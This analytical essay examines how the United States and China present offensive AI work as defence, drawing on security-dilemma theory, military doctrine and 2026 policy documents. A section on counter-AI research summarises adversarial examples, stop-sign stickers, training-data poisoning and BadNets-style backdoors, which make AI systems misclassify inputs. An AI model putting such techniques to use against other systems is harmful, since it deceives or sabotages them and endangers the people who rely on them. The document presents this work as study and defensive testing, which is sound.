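# Offensive AI research justified as defence, and the US–China security dilemma

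## The security dilemma and three kinds of offensive AI work

The United States and China are both building artificial intelligence (AI) for use in attack, and both study ways to make an opponent's AI fail. Officials in each country describe this work as defence or as a response to what the other is doing, and they may well mean it. Governments that only want safety can still arm against each other. Scholars of international relations call this the *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes to be safer make another state less safe, so the other responds in kind. *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (Quincy Institute, 2022) describes the result as a "tightening spiral of hostility" that leaves neither side better off.

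Some rivalries are not security dilemmas, because one state wants what its neighbours have. Conciliation then invites more demands. Much of the argument over American and Chinese offensive AI is about whether fear or ambition drives it, and the two answers would require roughly opposite policies.

### Why states have to guess

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts states with a householder who fears burglars and can bar the windows without threatening anyone else. States have no police to call and no court that can enforce a promise. Political scientists call this condition *anarchy*, meaning the absence of any authority above the state, not disorder. Under anarchy, many of the steps a government can take to protect itself, such as building a bigger navy, gaining a new ally or securing a buffer zone, also make it more able to harm others.

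British leaders before the First World War had trouble seeing the security dilemma in their own case. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis judges Grey half right, because the Germans knew that in any quarrel the Royal Navy could threaten their colonies and trade, whether or not Britain intended that.

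The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side with no higher authority over them must fear attack, and that this fear drives them to acquire power, which compels the others to "prepare for the worst". In his account, the cycle continues because no group ever feels entirely secure, and it does not depend on any of them being malicious.

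The British historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at much the same idea in the same year. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) observed that each side sees only the enemy's sins while the fighting lasts, but that long afterwards the historian finds a conflict between "one half-right that was perhaps too wilful" and another that was perhaps too proud. His explanation rested more on human nature than on the lack of a world government. *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026), an essay comparing him with his contemporaries, interprets him as saying that "Hobbesian" fear hides peaceable intentions so thoroughly that even states anxious to avoid war become convinced it is coming. According to *`To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), a study of Herz, Butterfield held in a 1951 book that statesmen had no prospect of overcoming their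 mutual suspicion, but Herz disagreed.

A rival's actions alone cannot show whether its motives are offensive or defensive. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) pointed out that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Even a government that feels sure of its rival's good intentions today cannot be sure of the next leader's. Jervis gives the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a case where the answer depends on how far back one traces the motives. The Soviet missiles seem defensive if the aim was to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union. They seem offensive once one learns that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also wanted them as leverage over West Berlin. They seem defensive again if his aim in Berlin was to shore up East Germany and keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons.

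Good will alone does not solve the problem either, and Jervis used a story from Rousseau to explain why. If hunters all hold their posts, they catch a stag, which is everyone's first choice. But a hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit does better to chase one too, because the worst outcome is to be left at one's post with nothing. Arming is like chasing the rabbit, because each side would most like nobody to arm but fears being unarmed while the other side arms. In the harsher Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would most like to be the *only* one armed, so it is tempted to arm even if it isn't afraid. Jervis thought the dilemma depends most on how much a state would lose if the other side cheated. A state can wait to see what the other side does if it could survive being cheated, but not if a surprise attack could destroy it.

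A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, illustrates the pattern with railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a "defensive advantage". If only Russia did, it would gain an "offensive advantage". If both built, the two would cancel out at considerable expense. The author favoured building. He never listed the possibility that neither side would build, and he called the same sort of railway defensive if Britain owned it and offensive if Russia did.

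### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted two models of conflict. The *spiral model* assumes that both sides are *security seekers*, states that would be content if safe. (Jervis usually calls them status-quo powers.) Rivalry grows because each side misreads the other's defensive steps as aggression, so reassurance helps. In the *deterrence model*, rivalry grows because at least one side is an *expansionist state*, which would use an advantage to take more. Restraint then invites exploitation, and strength helps.

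*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare teaching handout based on the book, presents the two models as near mirror images. In the spiral model, a government punishes a rival and expects better behaviour. The rival, frightened or angry, behaves worse, so the government concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder. In the deterrence model, the original mistake is a concession. The rival takes it for weakness, demands more, and then disbelieves the government's eventual warning.

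The handout offers a psychological explanation for how governments can be caught in a spiral without noticing. Leaders believe that circumstances forced them to make their own hard moves, assume that the rival knows this, and so mistake its reaction for unprovoked malice. Patriotic schoolbooks can have the same effect on a whole society by leaving out the harm it did to others.

The choice between the models depends on what the rival wants and how it sees itself. Threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one and is only probing. Some aggressors sincerely believe they have been wronged, and conciliation may be safer with them. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong or when they increase its power to take more.

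Jervis later described an intermediate case, which he called a "deep" security dilemma. Both states would give up expansion if they could be made safe, but changes in relative power or technology make that safety unattainable, so reassurance fails even though neither side is greedy.

### Two variables and four cases

How badly all this bites depends, in Jervis's 1978 article, on two things.

The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on the *offence–defence balance*, which is whether it is easier and cheaper to attack or to defend with a given technology. Jervis asks how much a state must spend to offset its rival's spending on forces that could attack, and whether striking first gives an advantage with the forces already in hand. Suppose one state spends 100 million dollars on such forces, and each state can offset a dollar of the other's spending for 50 cents. The neighbour spends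 50 million, the first state responds with 25 million, and the responses keep shrinking. If offsetting a dollar costs 1.50 instead, the responses grow from 150 million to 225 million to 337 million and upward, and there is an arms race. If striking first gives an advantage, a crisis can turn into a war that neither government wanted.

The other variable is *distinguishability*, or how far an outside observer can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. Jervis gave it more weight, arguing that an advantage for the defence only softens the dilemma, while a clear difference between the two postures nearly abolishes it. Security seekers can then recognise each other, and an aggressor has to reveal its intentions before it attacks. Many people have doubted that such a difference exists. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that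 whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, replied that some cases are clear even if the boundary is blurred. Jervis mostly sided with Simon, since a fort cannot be used to invade and a weapon that works only by surprise is almost always meant for attack.

Putting the two variables together gives four cases.

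| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: Europe before 1914 | Dilemma, but a milder one: Europe's fortress wars, about 1660 to 1740 |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay: Western Europe in 1940 | Doubly stable: the US–Japanese naval limits of 1922 |

Jervis tied only the doubly dangerous case to a real and dated period, so the other three historical matches are looser.

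**Europe before 1914.** Bismarck's wars had been quick, cheap and decisive, and statesmen expected the next one to be the same. They signed up allies in advance, watched each other's army budgets closely, and believed that whoever mobilised first might win outright. The same armies could defend a frontier or cross it, so states could not infer each other's intentions from them. Jervis admits that the case fits his theory imperfectly. Germany's policy was badly chosen in any case, and the theory has trouble explaining why the powers got through several earlier crises without fighting. Trenches and machine guns in fact favoured the defender, so the damage came from leaders' mistaken belief that the attacker had the advantage.

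Jervis thought that most of history resembles the era of fortress wars. Storming a fortress is hard, so a state can take its time responding to a neighbour's new regiments. But the armies and mobile guns that support a fortress can also support an invasion, so the security dilemma remains. Jervis quotes the historian John Nef on one such period, from about 1660 to the outbreak of the War of the Austrian Succession in 1740, in which defenders regained much of the advantage they had lost to artillery. Other states can learn little about a state's aims from the kind of weapons it buys, though they may learn something from the amount.

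**Western Europe in 1940.** Most delegates to the interwar disarmament conferences accepted that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to a state planning an attack, though they agreed on little else. Germany built an army around mobility, while France relied on fortified lines. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain, the British Prime Minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. There was a warning, as Jervis's scheme predicts, but it did not save France because the offence turned out to have the advantage. The example is imperfect, since French tanks held together in reserve might have cut off the German breakthrough. Jervis's own example was hypothetical and involved two nuclear powers that keep their missiles on submarines when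 submarines have become easy to hunt.

The United States could not defend the Philippines without also being able to threaten Japan's home islands. In 1922, at the Washington Naval Conference, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each could then defend its own waters but would struggle to attack across the ocean. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as a strength "insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". The arrangement lasted only as long as both sides were content with what they had, and by 1941 Japan was trying to take Malaya and the Dutch East Indies.

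Scholars still dispute whether the two variables matter this much. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) argues that the dilemma and the attractions of cooperating both vary, even though anarchy does not. Rosato (2026) counters in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers *always* face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, finding out whether AI favours the attacker would tell us rather little about how Washington and Beijing will behave, whereas if Jervis is right, it is one of the first things to find out.

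### Three kinds of offensive AI work

*Offensive AI work* means research on using AI to attack, on attacking AI systems, or on stopping a rival's AI programme. People often treat these as the same, but they threaten different things.

**AI used to attack** is the most familiar kind. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, define it as AI "designed or utilized to conduct attacks, exploit vulnerabilities, or disrupt systems and societies", and their examples include automated hacking tools and autonomous weapons. A military might use a cyber agent (a program that plans and carries out its own steps) to find a way into an air-defence network, a drone that selects its own target, or software that sifts surveillance footage and proposes what to strike. The definition covers harm to society as a whole rather than harm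 by one state to another, so it leaves open which side started the conflict.

**Counter-AI** means methods for deceiving, degrading or disabling an opponent's AI systems. The attacker need not use AI. A decoy might be a plywood tank that the enemy's image-recognition software classifies as real. A deceptive input might be a pattern painted on a truck that makes the software classify it as a bus. An attacker with access to the training data can add mislabelled pictures so that, months later, the software misses one type of vehicle. An army that expects to face AI-guided drones has an obvious defensive reason to want these methods. Its opponent also has a reason to worry, because a method that blinds a drone might also blind a warning system just before an attack. Jervis found the same problem with anti-aircraft missiles. They look as defensive as a weapon can, but Egypt could not have attacked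 Israel in 1973 without them.

**Action to stop a rival's AI programme** targets a capability that the rival may not have yet. A state could cut the power to the data centre where its rival trains new models, or plant a fault in the chips on their way there. Corrupting training data can also belong here, if the purpose is to spoil the programme rather than to fool one system in the field. US export controls, which keep critical technology from Chinese buyers, are a borderline case because they withhold technology without damaging anything. Beijing may give that distinction less weight. Xiao (2025), writing from Tsinghua University in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, reports that China views export controls, investment screening and company blacklists as an attempt to contain its AI development.

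### Why the United States and China

Other countries do offensive AI work too, but the US and China have to fear a decisive lead mainly from each other. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) called them the two leading producers of AI and thought the technology would sharpen the dilemma between them because it adds two unknowns. The first is how armies would use it. In the 1930s the great powers all knew roughly what tanks, radar and aircraft could do, and German tactics still took them by surprise. The second is how powerful it would become, which leaves each side worrying about an edge it could never make up. In Jervis's terms, being the one caught out looks very damaging.

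Xiao goes through Herz's conditions and finds that the rivalry meets them. No binding treaty governs AI. Each side is suspicious of the other. Washington writes openly of "winning the AI race" in its AI Action Plan, and Beijing sees an effort to preserve American hegemony. Both sides have taken precautions, but neither feels safer. Xiao writes from one side of the rivalry, though fairly even-handedly, and assumes that both states are security seekers, which a believer in the deterrence model would contest.

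Those who accept the diagnosis usually propose *confidence-building measures* first. These are modest, voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that reduce misreading between rivals without limiting their weapons. Meserole, for example, suggests that armed forces demonstrate new AI tactics in public, as the Chinese navy did with a fleet of more than 50 drones. Xiao believes that Washington and Beijing must rebuild some basic trust before any such measure on AI can work, but the measures are themselves meant to build trust.

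## How American officials and researchers present offensive AI as defence

American officials described attack as a form of defence before they had much offensive AI. The argument took its present shape in 2018, in plans for operating inside foreign computer networks, and officials later applied it to AI. They argue that rivals are already attacking, that a defender who waits at home will lose, and that attacks are therefore best stopped close to where they start. Researchers who study how to fool or corrupt AI systems usually argue instead that nobody can repair a weakness without finding it first. In 2026, officials often make neither argument and write simply of winning a race.

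### Defend forward and persistent engagement

The Department of Defense (2018) opened the public summary of its cyber strategy by arguing that American military power deterred rivals from open war but not from cyber operations. The department accused China of steadily taking sensitive information from government and business, and Russia of using cyber operations to influence the American public. It argued that, together, such operations were wearing down the country's military lead and its economy, even though they fell short of armed conflict.

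The department responded partly by strengthening security at home. But an intruder has to get past a network's defenders only once. So the department also adopted a doctrine called *defend forward*, under which US forces disrupt hostile cyber activity "at its source", including activity too minor to count as armed conflict.

Suppose a hacking group rents a server in a third country and loads it with software for attacking a port in California. An American team breaks into the server, copies the software so that the port can recognise it, and wipes the machine. In the Pentagon's view, the team has defended the port, because it would have had no reason to be there if the group had not been preparing an attack, but the group and the server's owner will call it a break-in.

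*Persistent engagement* adds that US forces should do this all the time. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, which runs the US military's cyber operations, argued in 2019 that "we cannot operate episodically" and "must take this fight to the enemy". He thought a force that was always active would disrupt more plots than one that only scouted occasionally. Access to a foreign network can also take months to gain and may vanish when the owner updates the software, so a force that waits for a crisis may have no way in when one comes.

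The same practical reason makes the doctrine harder to accept as purely defensive. In the 2018 summary, the promise to defend forward comes right after a promise to collect intelligence and prepare cyber capabilities for use in a crisis or a war. The department also planned to exploit its rivals' growing dependence on computers once a war began. A foothold in a military network that lets an American team watch hackers today might let it switch off a radar later, and the network's owner cannot know which use the team intends.

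An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, compared defend forward with an older Pentagon term, "active defense", which means limited offensive action and counterattacks that deny the enemy a contested position. (China's armed forces use the same term for their own doctrine.) The comparison is useful because a counterattack to hold a hill is offensive in method and defensive in purpose. But it makes the newer doctrine look somewhat more defensive than it is, because troops defending a hill are usually already on it, while defend forward involves operations on servers in other countries.

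"Hunt forward" missions raise no such difficulty. In these, American teams search a partner country's networks for intruders, with the partner's help. General Joshua Rudd, the present head of Cyber Command, wrote that there were more than two dozen of these missions in 2025 (*Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, 2026). The teams often publish the malicious software they find so that others can defend against it too.

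The Biden administration continued the defend forward policy introduced under its predecessor. The Department of Defense's *DoD 2023 Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023) records a significant number of operations under the policy since 2018. The 2018 strategists had also promised to promote norms against damaging civilian infrastructure in peacetime and to develop confidence-building measures for cyberspace. They evidently thought the United States could both disrupt its rivals early and reassure them.

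### From networks to AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, applied similar reasoning to AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. Its final report, published in March 2021, has two parts, "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition". The commissioners argued that people cannot respond fast enough to attacks directed by AI, so a country without military AI would be unable to defend itself against one that had it. They wanted the armed forces ready to use AI widely by 2025.

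The commission also opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that Russia or China would comply. Rousseau's hunter reasons the same way when he leaves his post because he expects the others to leave theirs. A country can reason like this without wanting to use the weapons first, and the commission presented the United States as a country with a great deal to protect. But the goals in the two halves of the report, defending the country and winning a technology competition, could conflict. A country can defend itself without winning such a competition, and might frighten other countries by winning one.

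### The January 2026 memo

The second half had largely replaced the first by 9 January 2026, when the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued its AI strategy. In the six-page memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to speed up what he called America's "Military AI Dominance".

Hegseth's main premise is that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy", but names no rival state and describes nothing that a rival has done. He says the pace of American commercial innovation is fuelling the race. The 2018 strategy, by contrast, opened with a list of Chinese and Russian offences that readers could check and dispute.

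This matters for the security dilemma because a state that arms in response to particular threats can, in principle, stop when those threats end. Hegseth gives no condition for stopping. Either a security-seeking state that believed second place was dangerous or an expansionist state could have written his memo, so Beijing would learn little from it about which kind of state it faces.

He ordered seven "pace-setting projects", and only some of them have a stated connection to defence.

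| Project | What Hegseth asked for | Stated link to defence |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat units and technology firms compete to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it | Partial: covers fighting an opponent that has AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking targets | None |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster AI-driven simulation of combat | Staying ahead of adversaries that use AI |
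| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years | None |
| Project Grant | Changing deterrence from fixed postures to "dynamic pressure" | Deterrence |
| GenAI.mil | Leading American AI models for three million military and civilian staff | None |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for the department's routine work | None |

Swarm Forge is the closest to counter-AI, since learning to fight an AI-equipped force includes learning how to make its AI fail. Project Grant is the oddest, because deterrence normally means persuading a rival to leave things as they are, while states apply pressure when they want something to change. Hegseth gave the project a single line in the public memo, so it is hard to know how much to read into the word "pressure".

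In the memo's best-known sentence, Hegseth asks the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, *alignment* means how far a system does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth doesn't define the word, and he may have partly meant agreement among offices, since much of the memo is about removing bureaucracy. The consequences are mostly the same either way, because he also told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and set up a monthly board that can waive testing and security rules not in statute.

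There is a reasonable case for the claim. Armies have often gone to war with unfinished equipment, and a tool that works fairly well now may save more lives than a better one that arrives after the fighting. If an opponent already has such tools, delay also leads to deaths. But Hegseth did not make this case in any detail. He did not estimate the risk of moving too slowly or the risk of using imperfect tools, and he treated them as if a commander could trade one for the other. In a tense standoff they may be the same risk, since an AI agent that misreads its instructions could start the war that moving fast was supposed to help win. If Chinese commanders accept the same argument, both countries will field less reliable systems and neither will gain an advantage.

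The Department of the Air Force (2026) gave two reasons for pursuing AI in its AI strategy, which it cleared for publication in April. It argued that threats had become too fast and too numerous for human operators to handle alone, and that adversaries were "investing heavily to erode our advantage". The first reason would justify AI that intercepts missiles, but under the second, a rival's progress is a threat whatever the rival plans to do with it. The department's stated aim was "AI dominance in the Air and Space domains".

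### The cyber strategy and the April testimony

The White House kept more of the language of defence but stretched its meaning. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, released on 6 March 2026, calls for the government to defeat cyber adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems", which nearly repeats the wording of the earlier "defend forward" doctrine. AI agents are to help with "network defense and disruption", a phrase that presents protecting one's own networks and disabling other people's as one task. The White House also promised AI tools to detect, divert and deceive intruders, and better security for American data centres and models.

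Officials' examples stretch the idea of defence further than the doctrine does. To show that the United States will act "to defend our interests in cyberspace", the White House cited the seizure of online scammers' money, support for the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, and the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. Blinding a foreign government's defences during a raid protects the raiding party, but unlike disabling a server that is about to attack a hospital, it counts as national defence only if the term covers protecting almost any American interest.

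Observers disagree about how new this is. RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, a collection of reactions from a London defence institute, presents the priority on striking adversaries before they can act as a major departure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026), each of the six policy pillars mirrors earlier government policy. The congressional analysts are more convincing on the doctrine itself, because the 2018 summary already mentioned pre-empting attacks on critical infrastructure. The larger change is that the government talks more openly about offence and counts more purposes as defence. The White House also wants to pay or otherwise encourage private companies to disrupt hostile networks, which, according to the RUSI commentary, might work against criminals but not against states.

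Katherine Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, gave the fullest justification of offensive work in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, her testimony to a House committee on 21 April. She argued that China had moved from spying to planting disruptive tools inside American infrastructure, where they could delay a military deployment. She added that hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using AI, and cited a February report from Google that attackers were using its Gemini model at every stage of an operation. She concluded that a resilient defence was necessary but that a "purely defensive posture is no longer sufficient".

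Sutton's evidence supports using AI for defence better than using it for offence. If hackers use AI, defenders probably need it too, to sift alerts and close holes at a matching speed. The case for offensive AI also depends on American attacks causing rivals to attack less. Sutton asserted this when she called the willingness to project power in cyberspace "essential to achieving peace through strength". But eight years after the United States began defending forward, she also described the Chinese groups as "undeterred" and said that they persisted even after discovery. Perhaps the policy was too timid, as she implied. In the spiral model, however, a government that sees its rival behave worse always concludes that it was too mild, so the groups' persistence alone cannot show whether she is right.

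Elsewhere in the statement, the aims are broader. Sutton wanted to defeat cyber attacks that hamper the armed forces' "primacy, mobilization, or operational impunity", though a defender would not normally need impunity. Two of her three priorities were to deny adversaries freedom of movement in cyberspace and to "Organize to Dominate".

In written testimony to the Senate a week later, Rudd said that China is confronting the United States in cyberspace and expanding its influence in the Pacific "while insisting that it is only acting to defend itself". This fits the deterrence model, because Rudd treats China's defensive language as cover for expansion. He has some grounds for this view, since Beijing has built a large cyber force and American officials have repeatedly found Chinese hackers in civilian infrastructure.

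The test also counts against the United States. Rudd listed Cyber Command's part in the Venezuelan operation under the heading "Defending the Homeland". A Chinese officer could change very few words and write that the United States extends its power in Latin America while insisting that it is only defending itself. Rudd came close to admitting the symmetry on AI when he wrote that adversaries use it "for similar purposes as we do". This did not reassure him. He thought the advantage goes to whichever side collects data and updates its models fastest "while also denying similar advantages to adversaries".

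Cyber Command has used a defensive argument to seek more money for AI. According to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, it asked for 5 million dollars for AI in cyber operations in fiscal 2026 and 138 million for fiscal 2027. In its budget documents, the command justifies the request by the need to spot malicious activity and respond to it faster than people can. However, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) describes the job of the command's first AI officer as bringing AI into both offensive and defensive operations.

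By September Sutton was putting less weight on hackers. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that she told a conference that commanders were asking for far more cyber operations than the force could supply. She said cyber was no longer only for countering malicious hackers and had become "an integrated tool of cyber warfare". Denying data to an enemy before a physical attack, she said, would bring "greater safety for our troops". What offence was said to protect had changed again. In 2018 it was mainly American networks and infrastructure, and now it was the soldiers who carry out the attack.

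Sutton's office was then finishing a new cyber strategy for the department. The Record reported that she had told Congress the White House document gave consistent guidance. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials had previewed an emphasis on offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry.

### Research on attacking AI systems

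Counter-AI research has a separate and, on the whole, better justification. An AI system that learns from data can fail in ways its designers never see in normal use, and the most reliable way to find these failures is to cause them deliberately. Security specialists call this *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf.

The academic literature mostly presents offensive research as defence. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017), of the University of California, Berkeley, studied small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. An earlier team had reported a defence that cut the success rate of such attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner devised stronger attacks that beat it every time, and offered them as a benchmark for later defences. Without that work, people might have gone on trusting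 a defence that these attacks could defeat.

Other researchers justified their attacks by pointing to public safety. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) showed that a few stickers could make an image classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The researchers argued that building resilient systems requires understanding such attacks, since driverless cars and other machines depend on similar software. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that when a company pays someone else to train a model, a dishonest trainer can build in a hidden fault that appears only when the model sees a particular mark. The New York University team presented the finding as a reason to develop ways of inspecting models before use.

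None of the three papers bases its argument on a foreign threat. All three are public, so Chinese engineers can use them to protect systems as easily as American engineers can. This makes the claim that the research is defensive more believable, but it also helps attackers.

Of all the American military work on attacking AI, the programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) is the easiest to accept as defence. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, announced it in 2019. Hava Siegelmann, who ran GARD, argued that researchers had hurried to make machine learning useful and had neglected how easily someone could corrupt or deceive it. The programme had three parts: a theory of what makes a system defensible, defences that work against many kinds of attack, and a test bed for measuring them. Its teams released several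 of their tools and datasets to the public.

A later DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is harder to classify. DARPA started from the premise that researchers had shown many attacks in the laboratory, including corrupted training data and misleading patterns on objects, but nobody knew how well they worked against military systems in the field. SABER therefore sets up a permanent red team with the counter-AI tools and skills to assess American AI-enabled drones and vehicles under realistic conditions. The purpose is clearly protective, but the team will also learn which attacks work outdoors, against moving machines, and when the attacker has limited knowledge of the target. An army would want to know the same things before attacking someone else's drones.

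Sutton gave the official version of this case in July, at a Washington think tank's conference for congressional staff. In *Remarks of Katherine Sutton* (Sutton, 2026), she compared AI to the Global Positioning System, which gave American forces so great an advantage that it became a target. She said AI would become a target too, and that enemies might poison the data that models learn from, copy a model by training another on its answers (distillation), or study a system's behaviour until they can predict its mistakes. Left unprotected, she warned, AI could turn "our own intelligence and automated defenses against us".

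In the same speech Sutton said that AI in American hands would find weaknesses in American systems and "scale our operations", while in an adversary's hands it "directly threatens our weapons systems, our logistics, and our personnel". The 1903 British railway memorandum similarly called one kind of railway defensive or offensive depending on who built it. Sutton may be right about the adversaries, but her contrast doesn't show it, because it rests on who owns the technology, and a Chinese official could draw the same contrast with the countries reversed.

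### Four justifications, and one that is not a defence

American texts give four reasons for regarding offensive AI work as defensive, often without distinguishing between them. The most useful way to tell them apart is by what would have to happen before the work could stop.

| Justification | The claim | Examples | When the work could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | Stop attacks before they arrive | Department of Defense, White House | When the rival stops attacking |
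| Parity | Rivals have AI, so the United States needs it too | Rudd, the 2021 commission | When the two sides are level |
| Testing one's own systems | Find weaknesses before an enemy does | GARD, SABER, Sutton in July | When the systems hold up |
| Deterrence | A visible ability to strike keeps rivals from attacking | Sutton in April | When the rival is convinced |
| Dominance | The United States must stay ahead | Department of War, Department of the Air Force | Never |

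Testing is the strongest of these justifications because it assumes nothing about the rival. A state should want to know how its own software fails even if its neighbours are friendly, and if that is its only concern, it can publish much of what it learns.

Pre-emption depends on good evidence that an attack is coming. A defender can fairly claim to have such evidence about a server full of malicious code, but the claim is much weaker for a rival's research laboratory. Pre-emption also depends on acting against a specific threat, and officials who talk about imposing costs on adversaries in general have moved away from that. After Rudd's hearing, AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, quoted Sutton as saying that malicious actors "have and will feel the consequences of their action". Such consequences come after an attack, so they are punishment, which may deter further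 attacks but does not prevent the one that prompted it.

Offensive AI is harder to use as a deterrent than a missile, which deters because the other side can see it. A secret way into a network, or a trick that blinds a particular drone, usually stops working soon after the other side learns of it. The United States can advertise its general skill, as the White House did with Venezuela and Iran, but a rival then has to guess the details, and a frightened planner may overestimate what the United States can do.

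Officials most often begin with parity, arguing that because adversaries also use AI, the United States needs as much of it as they have. They usually conclude, however, that the United States must move first, keep its lead or achieve "overmatch", a military term for overwhelming superiority. That conclusion needs a further premise, most obviously that China would misuse a lead and America would not. This belief is defensible, and many Americans hold it for reasons unrelated to AI. But it is a claim about the character of the two states, which places the argument inside the deterrence model, and official texts rarely defend it as such.

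On 20 November 2026, the day after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, paraphrases this remark except for the word "dangerous". The idea makes some practical sense, since a country with better AI may find and repair its weak points before an attacker with worse AI can reach them.

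This reasoning also treats dominance as a kind of defence. Two countries can both have secure networks and drones that are hard to fool, but they cannot both be ahead. If American safety requires a lead, Chinese laboratories threaten the United States by catching up, even if nobody uses their models to attack anything. A Chinese government that reasoned as Bessent did would feel threatened until its laboratories had caught up.

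## How Chinese officials and researchers present offensive AI as a response

Chinese officials say China would never strike first, so they present whatever the armed forces build as a means of responding to attack. As stated, this position is more restrained than the American case for stopping attacks at their source, but how restrained it is in practice depends on what Beijing counts as an attack. Papers written for foreign governments are mostly about restraint, while articles for Chinese officers are mostly about defeating an enemy that uses AI.

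### Active defence

*Active defence* is China's official military principle. China stays on the defensive in strategy, but its forces may attack in operations once it judges that someone has attacked it. Mao Zedong set out the idea in 1936, after much stronger Nationalist armies had spent years trying to surround and destroy the Red Army. The Red Army would lose if it held fixed lines, so Mao preferred to give ground, wait for the enemy to spread out, and then strike its isolated units. He thought this was the only real defence, describing it as defence "for the purpose of counter-attacking and taking the offensive".

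The Chinese government restated the principle in its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*. It promised not to attack unless attacked, but to "surely counterattack if attacked", and it paired a defensive strategy with offence at the operational and tactical levels. In a 2019 commentary on the paper, *China's defense policy defense-oriented, peace-oriented*, the state news agency Xinhua contrasted this policy with the pre-emptive strategies of "certain world powers".

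Chinese strategists have explained that the promise does not always forbid China from firing first. In *The Science of Military Strategy*, an Academy of Military Sciences textbook published in English in 2005, Peng Guangqian and Yao Youzhi distinguish the political "first shot" from the tactical one. If another party violates China's sovereignty or territory, they count that as the political first shot, and Chinese forces may then fire the tactical one.

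If Taiwan declared independence, Beijing, which claims the island as its territory, could treat the declaration as an attack. A Chinese unit might then feed false images to the software that monitors the Taiwan Strait for approaching ships, hours before anyone launched a missile. Chinese officers could sincerely call this a counterattack, though the crew at the warning station would see it as the start of a war. China still calls its 1979 invasion of Vietnam a "self-defensive counterattack".

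Unlike the American principle of defend forward, which widens the range of places where a defender may act, China's principle of active defence widens the range of events that count as an attack. Such an event must occur before China may strike, a condition that defend forward lacks, but Beijing alone decides whether it has occurred.

AI makes the principle harder to follow. A state that promises to strike only after being attacked must be able to survive the attack. If AI helps an attacker find mobile missile launchers or break into command networks within minutes, the state may have little left to counterattack with. A Chinese planner who believes this has a good defensive reason to build faster systems, and also a reason to interpret "attack" broadly in a crisis.

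### The official line, 2019 to 2025

In the 2019 white paper, officials gave two reasons for modernising the armed forces. The first was that the United States had "provoked and intensified competition among major countries" and was expanding its nuclear, space, cyber and missile-defence forces. The second was that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had not finished mechanising and faced a widening technological gap, while war shaped by AI was "on the horizon".

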